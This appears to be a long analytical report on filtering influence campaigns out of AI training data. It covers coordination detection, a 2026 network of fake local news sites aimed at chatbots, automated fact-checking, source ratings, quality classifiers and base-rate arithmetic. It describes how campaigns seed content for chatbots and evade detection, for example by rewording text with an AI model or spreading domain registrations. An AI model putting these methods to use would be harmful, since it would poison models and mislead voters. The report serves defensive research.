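To estimate how similar two sites would be by chance, the developer scores many pairs of unrelated sites that write about similar elections. If only one such pair in a hundred scores above 0.3, the developer keeps the link between A and B and drops the other two, leaving a cluster of two sites and one site on its own. The comparison sites need to cover similar elections because, compared with random web pages, almost any two articles about the same candidate would look suspiciously alike. Even if the match between A and B isn't a coincidence, it may come from a shared source, such as a press release by Jane Doe that both sites copied.

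Real systems compare whole pages and usually look for longer runs of words. They also compare short numerical fingerprints instead of the full text, because a crawl of 2.2 billion pages contains more than two billion billion pairs of pages to compare. Developers already run software like this to remove duplicates. If they recorded the matches, they could see which sites repeatedly publish each other's text.

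A campaign can evade the score by rewording its text. If site B had written "For anyone worried about taxes, Jane Doe has the better plan", it would share no run of three words with site A, and an AI model can write thousands of such versions. The developer could catch more campaigns by comparing meanings instead of words, but this would also catch more movements, because everybody who supports Doe for the same reasons would look coordinated.

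### How well detection works

On social media, these methods are good at finding campaigns. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) examined Twitter's public archive of accounts from hidden political campaigns. On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts had posted or reposted the same messages as other accounts in the campaign at nearly the same time. Regular users hardly ever did this. The researchers think this is partly because people paid to imitate ordinary citizens take instructions from above, and many have little reason to do more than copy and paste.

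Regular users are easy to tell apart from a campaign, though. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) set a harder task by including legitimate communities with honest reasons to act together, such as members of the US Congress. The researchers trained a classifier on daily patterns of coordination and measured it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of campaign activity found (1 is perfect). The classifier scored 0.98 on later activity by campaigns in its training data, but 0.71 on unfamiliar activity, mainly because of false alarms. The lower score is more relevant to a developer, who would mostly face unfamiliar activity.

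*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in the 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2021) estimates how coordinated each online community was, rather than classifying it as coordinated or not. These communities included party supporters and women protesting against a rise in their pension age. A sincere movement can score highly because it is well organised. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey by Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), treats authenticity and harmfulness as separate questions, and researchers have had much less success with those than with detecting coordination.

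The evidence has two other weaknesses for a developer. The known campaigns are those that Twitter caught and chose to publish, so nobody knows how well the methods work on the ones it missed. The studies are also about accounts, which may post dozens of times a day, whereas a website may publish a few articles and stop.

A cluster can also contain both a campaign and a movement. In *Acting the Part*, Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018) found Internet Research Agency accounts posing as activists on both sides of arguments about Black Lives Matter. Real activists shared some of the fake accounts' posts. A developer that downweighted everyone in such a cluster would penalise the real activists along with the impostors.

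### Thirty-seven local news sites

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, signs of coordination exposed a network of websites whose operator nobody could identify. Johnson (2026) reported on 15 October, in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, that the Israeli security firm VisionHeight had found sites with names like Wolverine State Report and Peach State Bulletin. The firm first counted 37 sites in six states, then 460 pages of content across at least 14 states. Each state usually had five or six sites, some styled as news and others as opinion, and the sites cited one another. Hundreds of times, they called a candidate "the stronger choice" for voters who cared about a particular issue, changing little except the issue.

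Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises NPR's further investigation. All 37 sites were set up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. Ten posed as local news outlets, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. One of these, the Kalamazoo Beacon, claimed to report on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about the candidate Sean McCann. The party's House campaign committee and JoAnna Mendoza, another of the candidates, denied involvement.

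NPR put 37 questions to several AI systems on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 of its answers, while Gemini never did. The sites were only five weeks old, so ChatGPT must have found them by searching. They may still end up in training data, because their operator explicitly allowed AI companies' crawlers.

Readers would take the Kalamazoo Beacon for a local paper and a second site that agreed with it for a second opinion. The registration times and shared design make it very likely that one operator runs all the sites. If so, they are not independent, whoever that operator is. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, who studies influence campaigns, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to write for chatbots but that posing as news outlets crosses into deception. She thought the operator should disclose the funding or at least indicate "that this is a linked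 effort".

A candidate can use much the same technique honestly. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots didn't mention his focus on small businesses. According to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), he published questions and answers about himself on his campaign site, and the chatbots' answers improved. Many of the network's articles also use a question-and-answer format, but Lloyd's readers could see whose site they were reading.

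### Honest texts that look coordinated

The same detector would flag NPR's article about the network, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), because local public radio stations in Colorado, Kentucky and Nevada all put it on their websites.

| Trace | The fake local news sites | NPR's local stations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | One sentence, repeated hundreds of times with small changes | One article of about 2,000 words |
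| Timing | 36 of 37 sites registered within eight minutes | Same publication time, 9:00 on 30 October |
| Set-up | A file listing articles for AI systems on every site | The same publishing system |
| Links | Sites in the same state cite one another | Code on every copy gives NPR's page as the original |
| Who is behind it | Unknown | NPR |

The Colorado and Nevada copies of Huo's article have modification times one millisecond apart. The radio stations are the more tightly coordinated group in both text and timing. They differ in that every copy points to its source, so anyone who checks will see that the three copies come from one investigation. The same is usually true of wire stories in newspapers and of company press releases, as long as the reprint keeps the agency's or company's name.

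Shared prayers look even more like a centrally directed campaign. In March 2022 Pope Francis sent the world's Catholic bishops the text of a prayer consecrating Russia and Ukraine to the Virgin Mary and asked them to join him in saying it on the 25th. Parishes on several continents posted the same words about a war in the same week because one man had asked for the prayer to be said. They were open about this, and the purpose was to pray together.

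Petitions are harder, because identical wording can come from willing signers or from invented ones. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies filed about 8.5 million comments against the rule, mostly using real people's names without their consent, and one college student filed 7.7 million in favour under made-up names. Advocacy groups also collected form letters from people who did agree to sign. Comparing the text would have grouped genuine signers with fake ones, so investigators needed evidence about whether the named people existed and had consented.

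Reasonable people will disagree about the case of Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owns local television stations across the United States. In March 2018 the company had dozens of its news anchors read a script warning viewers about false and one-sided news. The anchors were real and Sinclair's ownership was public, but each anchor seemed to be speaking for a local newsroom. Viewers learned how many others were reading the same words only when the website Deadspin edited the clips together. A strict reader of the previous section's test might count this as misstating who was behind the text, while a more lenient one would say that employees read their employer's words all the time.

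### Networks on both sides

Both American parties have made sites that look like local news, and the sites differ in how much they disclose. In 2014 the National Republican Congressional Committee launched about two dozen, with names like Central Valley Update, to attack Democratic candidates. According to Time's *Republican Group Rolls Out Fake News Websites*, the committee disclosed in a box at the bottom of the page that it had paid for them. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) describes at least 51 sites that followed a similar template and mixed local sport with political news heavily slanted towards Democrats. In 2026 a site called The North Carolinian advertised "Independent Journalism for North Carolina". Legum's *Senate GOP’s fake news website falsely links Democrat to murder* (2026) reports that the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican fundraising group, fully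 controls the site.

A test of coordination plus concealment treats these sites alike whichever party they help, but it may still remove more text from one side. The Tow Center's *Pink Slime*, whose title is a nickname for partisan sites posing as local news, found some with progressive funders and others with conservative ones. But the great majority belonged to one network, Metric Media, which has more than 1,100 sites and ties to conservative and pro-business groups. A developer that applied the test fairly to that collection would remove far more conservative than progressive text. Critics would call this bias, and the developer could answer them only by showing that it had treated the smaller progressive networks the same way.

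Common control doesn't reveal a political purpose either. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes one group that ran more than 200 sites of AI-written text. Such networks often exist to steal people's data or cheat advertisers. A developer has good reasons to discard them, but calling them influence campaigns would be a mistake.

### What coordination adds to concealment

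On its own, coordination shows that texts are not independent, so a developer can count them as fewer sources, as it could with the people who repeated the *Patriot* letter. If it finds k sites that publish the same material, it can give each a weight of 1/k, so that the cluster counts as one site. The 37 fake sites would then count as one, and so would 37 radio stations carrying Huo's article. That is fair to NPR, because there was only one investigation. The rule is less fair to a petition. Ten thousand signatures on one letter add no new argument, but they do show that ten thousand people agree, and a developer who counts them as a single page loses that information.

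Treating the texts as manipulation goes further and requires evidence that somebody hid the connection. The narrow test for concealment requires proof that a publisher misstated who was behind a text. Investigators may never find out who paid for it, but they don't need to if the sites present themselves as independent outlets and their registrations, wording and mutual citations point to one operator. The evidence is strongest when several of these signs of coordination agree, because any one of them can have an innocent cause. Two sites may share a sentence, for example, because both quoted the same speech.

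The combined test works best on crude operations. If someone registered the same 37 sites over several months through different companies, and had a model write each one in a different style, they would leave far less evidence.

A test for coordination also has nothing to compare when a campaign consists of a single site. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide controlled by one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, and designed to influence chatbots. In the Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. That is more influence than most networks achieve. To decide whether the guide was a problem, a developer would have to read it and check its accuracy.

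## Can developers judge a text by whether it is true or reliable?

Checking whether the Ballot Brief is accurate would be a content-based test. There is a good argument for using such tests more widely, because a false claim can do harm even if its publisher is open and sincere. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted under its own name that COVID-19 was not airborne. This was wrong, but a developer who looked only for false identities, hidden sponsors and secret coordination would have had no reason to give the post less weight. The RT article on biological weapons laboratories that Llama memorised also appeared under RT's own name.

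But a developer checking a page about the virus that month would probably have compared it with the WHO's advice. Content tests need some authority to compare a text with, so they inherit that authority's mistakes. How serious this is depends partly on whether the developer checks individual claims, rates whole websites or trains a classifier on examples of good text.

### Checking individual claims

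A fact-checker splits a text into claims, picks those that evidence could settle, looks for the evidence, and decides whether it supports each claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Professionals who do this by hand agree fairly well when rating the claims they choose to check. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* compared 11,639 articles by Snopes with 10,710 by PolitiFact, both American fact-checking organisations, and found 749 claims that both had checked. They gave 521 of these (70%) the same rating. The researchers read the other 228 cases and found only one real conflict, over whether "anyone", in a column by the politician Ben Carson about deporting people for voter fraud, meant immigrants or all Americans. The other differences had causes such as different rating scales (98 cases) and claims that were not quite the same (57 cases).

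This is good evidence that fact-checkers don't just follow their own politics. But the shared claims made up only about 6.5% of what the two organisations published, and fact-checkers tend to avoid claims they can't settle. In a 2018 study described in the same article, Chloe Lim found that PolitiFact and the Washington Post's fact-checker agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but much less on statements in between. Agreement was also lower when Renault and colleagues (2026) hired three professionals to rate 188 posts from X. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that the three agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. Grok, X's own chatbot, agreed with them 57.9% of the time, about as often as another fact-checker would have.

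Fact-checkers also publish much more about falsehoods than truths. Wack and Warren report that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's reach a verdict of true or mostly true. An archive of fact-checks can therefore help a developer find some false pages, but it isn't much help in deciding which other pages to trust.

No developer could hire enough people to check billions of pages, so software would have to do most of the checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. Without outside sources, standard models had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six ratings. Web search helped moderately. The best score rose to 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but the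 summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so this mostly shows that a model can look up an answer. The low scores also slightly understate the models' ability, because a model got no credit for answering "mostly false" when PolitiFact had rated the claim "false".

Those models are now old. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested a much newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, on two small sets of claims. They asked it the same questions with no evidence, with passages from a simple keyword search, and with evidence that human annotators had chosen.

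| Evidence supplied | Accuracy on 63 real-world claims | Accuracy on 55 climate claims from social media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The model did worse with poor evidence than with none, and on the real-world claims poor evidence cut accuracy by more than half. The gap between 81% and 87% is only four claims. The model did well from memory, possibly because it had seen published fact-checks of the same claims in training. Answers from memory would be fine for a chatbot user, but a developer who filtered training data this way would be passing on what one model had learned to the next. If the first model had learned from Chinese state media that China is a democracy, it might mark pages that contradict this as false.

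Finding good evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence through a fact-checking system built on a small open model. In the easier of two set-ups, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, and for 33 of them the model had all the evidence it needed. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model was given a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions and correctly concluded that the claim was false, but then gave "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported that verdict, a safeguard changed it to "not enough information". Larger models probably make fewer such errors, but even rare errors add up over billions of pages.

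A cheaper method is to match pages against a list of debunked claims. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes adding such a list, along with the company's ratings of publishers, to a chatbot. Ten leading chatbots repeated Russian false claims in 20% of their answers to 30 prompts, while NewsGuard's version never did. However, NewsGuard was testing its own product, and it tested answers to users rather than the filtering of training data. A filter that used the list on training data would also remove pages that debunk the claims, unless it could tell a page asserting that Zelensky banned Truth Social from one explaining that he didn't.

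### Questions that nobody has settled

Automated fact-checkers do worst on claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in a 2025 competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on such claims. Models also disagree about which questions are open. Wack and Warren collected Grok's answers to people who asked it to verify posts in early 2026, and found that it gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered. They then gave a sample of those posts to a Perplexity model, which reached a verdict on 167 of them and judged 100 accurate. It isn't clear which model was right, but filtering with one would produce a different training set from filtering with the other.

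People also mistake unsettled claims for false ones. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of false claims it removed. On 26 May it stopped removing the claim, citing ongoing investigations into the origin of the virus and the advice of public health experts.

Nobody had proved the claim true in the meantime, but scientists and officials were treating the question more openly as unresolved. On 30 March the WHO's director-general had said that all hypotheses remained open. On 14 May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release from a laboratory and natural spread from animals were both still viable explanations. PolitiFact withdrew a September 2020 article that had given its worst rating, "Pants on Fire", to a claim that the virus was made in a laboratory.

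An accidental release doesn't require a man-made virus, since researchers might have been studying a natural one. Facebook's rule was about the claim that the virus was man-made, which may well be false. Most US intelligence agencies concluded in August 2021, with low confidence, that nobody had engineered it. But Facebook was wrong to treat a probable answer as settled.

Facebook's error lasted three and a half months, but the company could undo it in a day. If a developer had used the same list to filter a training set that March, the resulting model would have known less about one side of the question for as long as people used it. A crude filter would also have removed careful articles about laboratory accidents, because they use many of the same words as posts about a manufactured virus. Honest, careful people could write such a list if they consulted the leading authority before it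 had reached a conclusion.

AI may be able to help with disputed posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested AI-written Community Notes on X and found that users across the political spectrum rated them more positively than notes written by people. A correction is unlikely to be simply partisan if people who usually disagree all find it helpful. But readers can find a note helpful even when it is inaccurate. In early 2021, for example, a note saying that scientists had ruled out a laboratory origin for COVID-19 might have satisfied many readers.

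### Rating whole websites

A developer can rate the publisher instead of checking every claim. The best-known ratings come from NewsGuard, whose analysts score each site out of 100 against nine criteria. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, the company covers more than 35,000 sources. It judges that a site scoring below 60 generally fails to meet basic standards of "credibility and transparency".

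Tests of whether a text is true or reliable can be content-based or viewpoint-neutral, and one 100-point scoring system used both in 2022. Five criteria about credibility were worth 75 points: not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content (22), gathering and presenting information responsibly (18), correcting errors (12.5), separating news from opinion (12.5) and avoiding deceptive headlines (10). Four about transparency were worth 25: disclosing owners and funding (7.5), labelling advertisements (7.5), saying who is in charge (5) and naming the writers (5). The criterion about false or misleading content is content-based, while those about owners, sponsors and staff are viewpoint-neutral.

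Adding the two together can give odd results. Suppose exiled journalists run an accurate news site but hide its owners, editors and writers to protect their families. The site loses 17.5 points. If it also has no corrections policy and mixes news with opinion, it loses another 25 and fails with 57.5. A site that repeatedly publishes falsehoods but meets every other criterion would pass with 78. The second case is unlikely, because a publisher who keeps printing falsehoods usually breaks other rules too, but the first is realistic. NewsGuard gives its clients a rating on each criterion, so a developer could use only the ones it cares about.

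Raters broadly agree about which news sites are better. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared ratings from six sources, including NewsGuard, Ad Fontes Media and a group of professional fact-checkers. The correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then combined the ratings, filling in missing ones with statistical estimates, and found that a single underlying score explained 68% of the variation. Reuters came out at the top and Natural News, a site known for false health claims, at the bottom.

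The sources generally agree, but they differ widely on some individual sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, the left-wing site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, another of the six sources, and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Small differences also matter if a developer uses a fixed cut-off. Fox News got 0.57 from NewsGuard and 0.61 from Ad Fontes, so a cut-off of 0.60 would remove it under NewsGuard's ratings and keep it under Ad Fontes's. Fox News is such a large site that the choice of supplier could noticeably change what a model learns about American politics.

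Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. Suppose that rater i gives a site the score

r_i = q + b + e_i

where q is the site's real reliability, b is a bias that all the raters share about that site, and e_i is an error that only this rater makes. If the individual errors are independent, averaging many raters makes them mostly cancel out, but it leaves b untouched. The shared bias even makes the raters agree more, since it pushes all their scores for the same site in the same direction. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that biases common to all the sources would survive in their combined score.

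Raters have a lot in common. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (2022) compares two rating organisations and notes that both use similar criteria, taken from principles of good journalism. Some raters also rely on reputation. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines existing ratings of 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries. One source is a ranking of the world's leading universities, and Science Feedback gives all 892 university domains on it the highest possible score. Most university websites probably deserve a high score, but a university's place in a research ranking is weak evidence that a professor's blog or a student newspaper is accurate.

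The ratings may still reflect more than prejudice. A shared bias can't easily explain why Natural News is at the bottom, because anyone can check some of its claims about cancer. Agreement is good evidence about sites that nearly everyone puts near the top or the bottom, but poor evidence for the order of those in the middle, where developers most need help.

A site's rating may also be a poor guide to a particular page. Lin and colleagues note that low-rated sites often reproduce accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press, and that high-rated ones can be slanted. The ratings cover only a tiny part of the web. Ostendorff's study of Common Crawl included 5.7 million hosts, more than 160 times the number of sources that NewsGuard rates. Analysts can't rate a site before they know it exists, and ChatGPT was citing the fake local news sites within weeks of their launch. Giving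 unrated sites a low weight penalises nearly every small publisher, but giving them a normal weight lets a campaigner avoid the ratings by registering a new domain. Ratings therefore work best for choosing among established news outlets, as long as the rating firms can resist political pressure over their scores.

### Training a classifier on examples of good text

A quality classifier, like the one in the Olmo pipeline, can score every page, including pages from sites that nobody has rated. OpenAI built an earlier filter for its 2020 model GPT-3. The examples of good text came from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the examples of ordinary text were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl.

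Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suited this test because students everywhere write about similar things, and the researchers could look up each school's neighbourhood by its postal code. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher on average. Each effect was modest. For example, a rise of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the population went with a rise of one point in the average score. But together the effects put students from poor rural areas at a clear disadvantage.

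The subject of an article made a bigger difference. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about five points. The filter seems to have learned to give higher scores to impersonal text on the kinds of subjects that newspapers and encyclopedias cover.

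The filter had not learned to recognise reliable reporting. The researchers also used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly, and with so many articles the researchers would probably have detected even a fairly small difference. The filter could assess only style, and unreliable outlets copy the style of reliable ones.

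Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found similar effects on a much larger scale. They took 10.3 million websites on which the creators describe themselves, and applied ten filters that developers had used. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of pages with a filter like GPT-3's would have removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored lower. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the filters mostly gave higher scores to pages by individuals than to those by organisations, partly because many company sites consist of short product descriptions.

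Since GPT-3, many developers have switched from filters that select text resembling Wikipedia to filters that select educational text or clear explanations. The Olmo pipeline also ranks pages within each topic, so an article about food is compared mainly with other articles about food. That should remove much of the advantage that political writing had in the school newspapers, but it doesn't prevent a filter from favoring a particular style or dialect within a topic.

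Those preferences have lasted. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined how filters treat African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, in which "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. Of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters tested on web text, 13 were more likely to remove this variety than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the other three had used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a developer can't predict a filter's bias just by looking at the examples behind it.

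The researchers also estimated how much African American Language remains in 12 public training sets. It made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational pages, which is roughly a thirtyfold drop. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers found these documents with software designed for tweets, and human readers saw features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked. Part of the drop may also occur because educational writing is mostly formal. Still, a filter like this would probably rank a witness's truthful account of a police raid, written in her own dialect, below a polished press release that gets the facts wrong.

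A developer could try to train a classifier to recognize true text directly, using text from highly rated sites as good examples and text from low-rated sites as bad ones. The classifier would learn whatever separates the two most easily, which might be tone, layout or subject instead of accuracy. Campaigners can copy those features, so a company like Piro could easily fool it.

### Where checking the truth works and where it doesn't

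Even a perfect fact-checker would pass some misleading text, including much of Hanover's article on war crimes in Gaza. Usmanova and colleagues give a shorter example, the claim that carbon dioxide levels were higher in some periods before the industrial era. The claim is true, but people often use it to suggest that the present warming is natural. The annotators marked it as having too little evidence, the model marked it as false, and the researchers considered the case debatable.

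Automated fact-checking has a standard label meant to cover selective use of evidence, "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking". Usmanova and colleagues found that the systems they compared had F1 scores of about 0.2 or lower on this label, and some never used it correctly. They partly blame the label itself, because it combines conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which are different problems. A developer who relied on such software would catch crude lies but miss text that misleads through skilled selection of evidence.

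Content tests are strongest for specific claims about past events that anyone can check against good evidence, such as the claim that Zelensky banned Truth Social. Clinical trials can also show that a supposed cancer cure doesn't work. In such cases a developer can give a false page less weight, whoever wrote it and however openly they paid for it. Even then, a developer shouldn't reject a whole site over a single error. The WHO's post about airborne spread was wrong, but that wasn't a good reason to discard its other advice.

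Claims about current wars are much harder to judge. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how officials, journalists, diplomats and influencers spread competing accounts from the first day of that year's war with Iran, along with far more manipulated content than in earlier conflicts. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) had already described AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled images from older wars. Developers of training data have an advantage over social media companies because they don't have to decide the same day. They could wait until a later model to judge claims about recent fighting, when investigators have had time to visit the sites. Some facts will stay hidden, particularly if one side controls access to the site.

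Waiting helps less when the law is disputed. A fact-checker can confirm a casualty figure or a minister's words, but whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza also depends on how judges interpret intent. South Africa took that question to the International Court of Justice in December 2023. The court took until 2007 to decide the genocide case that Bosnia brought against Serbia in 1993. Until the court rules on Gaza, a developer that marked either answer as false would be taking a side, but it could still check whether a page describes the state of the case correctly.

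Claims about value may contain nothing to fact-check. A developer could check the voting records of the candidates that the fake local news sites called "the stronger choice", but which candidate is better depends on what a voter wants. The reason for giving those sites less weight has to be that the same operator secretly ran them all.

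## How many mistakes would each test make, and who would bear them?

Every test will sometimes flag an honest page and sometimes miss a manipulative campaign. When a developer wrongly flags a page, its publisher loses influence over the model, usually without finding out, and users lose what they might have learned from the page. When the developer misses a campaign, the model may repeat the campaign's claims to users without warning.

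The false positive rate is the share of legitimate pages that a test flags, and the false negative rate is the share of campaign pages that it misses. The base rate is the share of all pages that come from campaigns. Precision is the share of flagged pages that come from campaigns. It depends on the other three numbers, and people tend to overestimate it when campaigns are rare.

### Why most flags can be wrong

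Suppose a developer has 10 million pages, and 0.5% of them (50,000) come from deceptive campaigns. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of the campaign pages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 45,000 campaign pages and misses 5,000. It also flags 199,000 of the 9,950,000 legitimate pages, so only about 18% of the 244,000 flagged pages come from campaigns.

In general, if b is the base rate, m the false negative rate and f the false positive rate,

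precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate. The Pravda network's pages made up about 0.002% of a monthly crawl, and at that rate fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right. State-coordinated text made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, and at that rate 43% of flags would be right. Among documents that named the most affected political figure or institution, the share was almost 24%, and 93% of flags would be right. Much of the state-coordinated text isn't deceptive, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic. They do suggest that a developer should use such tests on subjects where campaigns are common, not on the whole web.

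Reviewing whole domains instead of single pages makes the work manageable. Suppose the 10 million pages come from 100,000 domains of equal size, and campaigners run 500 of them. A test with the same error rates would flag 450 campaign domains and 1,990 legitimate ones, so precision would still be 18%. But at half an hour each, one person could check all 2,440 flagged domains in about seven months, compared with about 60 years for 244,000 flagged pages.

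A domain also provides more evidence than a page. The developer could test every page and flag a domain only if at least 10 of its 100 pages fail. An honest domain would have two failing pages on average. If the errors were independent, only about three of the 99,500 honest domains would be flagged, along with nearly every campaign domain. But real errors aren't independent, because whatever made the test flag one page, such as a dialect or a missing address, is probably present on the site's other pages too. Mistakes about domains also do more harm, since a wrongly flagged newspaper loses its whole archive.

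Requiring two different tests to agree can help in the same way. If each had the error rates in the example and their errors were independent, together they would catch 81% of campaign pages and wrongly flag 0.04% of the others, so 91% of flags would be right. In practice, some honest texts would fail both tests. An honest petition signed with pen names, for example, could look both coordinated and falsely signed.

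Precision can fall sharply when a classifier moves from a test collection to real websites. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to recognise disinformation sites that pose as news outlets. It used only technical details, such as the domain's name and age and the companies that registered and hosted it. On a test collection with roughly equal numbers of disinformation, news and other sites, it scored 0.95 for disinformation on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then ran it for five days on 1.3 million websites, checked 100 of those it flagged as disinformation, and found that only 5% of the flags were right.

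The researchers still thought the classifier was useful, because a person could quickly discard the false alarms, and it found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. But a developer who acted on the flags automatically would have penalised 19 other sites for each disinformation site caught. The drop probably happened partly because disinformation sites are rare. Another reason may be that only about a third of the disinformation sites in the training data were still online, compared with all the news sites, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise offline websites.

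### Why nobody knows the true error rates

Checking a sample of flagged pages gives a rough idea of precision. Estimating how many campaigns a test misses is much harder. In the example, 5,000 of the 9,756,000 unflagged pages belong to campaigns, so an investigator would have to read about 2,000 pages to find one. The investigator would also have to recognise it, which is hardest with the most skilful campaigns.

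Researchers therefore test their methods on campaigns that somebody has already caught. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, explain that this makes a detector of bots (automated social media accounts) look better than it is. Bots from the same operator tend to share quirks, so a detector that learns them will do well on that operator's other accounts but may fail against an operator nobody has caught. Asking the public doesn't solve the problem, because people often call someone a bot for reasons other than suspecting automation. *You are a Bot!* (2023), which studied such accusations on Twitter, warns researchers not to treat them as correct labels when training or testing detectors.

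The test collections may also be too easy. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) found that simple rules did nearly as well as the best bot detectors on widely used data. Cresci and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because the rules had been fitted to those collections, but they accept that it can expose biases in the data. High published scores are therefore doubtful.

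Vargas and colleagues tested a classifier for detecting coordinated campaigns on Twitter. On campaigns it had trained on, up to 98% of its alarms were right. On unfamiliar campaigns, 60–64% were right when campaigns made up a quarter of the test cases, and 28–45% when they made up a tenth and the classifier had trained on fewer of them. Campaigns are probably much rarer than that on the web. Some false alarms came on days when honest people had a reason to act together. The classifier wrongly flagged members of the US Congress around the 2019 State of the Union address, and British members of Parliament on Remembrance Sunday.

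In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) studied 26 known operations. Their methods could nearly always find a tightly synchronised group of accounts, but it wasn't always the operation they were looking for. The results also depended on what they counted as coincidence. For example, people who share a viral post at the same moment look suspicious unless the method allows for the post's popularity.

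Some campaigns are too small for any method to detect reliably. In Iannucci and colleagues' model, if k of n accounts are coordinating, the synchronisation between each pair has to exceed chance by roughly

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

standard deviations, as long as the group is fairly small. Among 10,000 accounts, that is about 1.24 for a group of 10 and 0.31 for a group of 100, so the smaller group has to be four times as synchronised. Combining four independent and equally strong kinds of evidence, such as shared links and shared hashtags, halves the amount needed.

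### The dispute over Botometer

Researchers have argued about errors in bot detection for years. Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, scored Twitter accounts on how closely they resembled known bots. Social scientists widely used it to estimate how many bots took part in political debates.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science*, tested the bot detector Botometer on 4,134 accounts. Nearly half were easy to classify, such as politicians and self-declared bots, and the rest came from a collection that Botometer's makers had labelled and used to train it. They adjusted the mix so that 15% were bots, an estimate for Twitter as a whole. At a cut-off that an earlier study had used, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to humans, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. When the humans were German politicians, 76% of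 the flagged accounts belonged to humans.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that Botometer scored 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019, possibly because its makers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated a study that had classed 9.9% of German parties' followers as bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same cut-off 20 months later, they got 51.8%. They inspected hundreds of flagged accounts from this and other work and found no "social bots", which they defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion.

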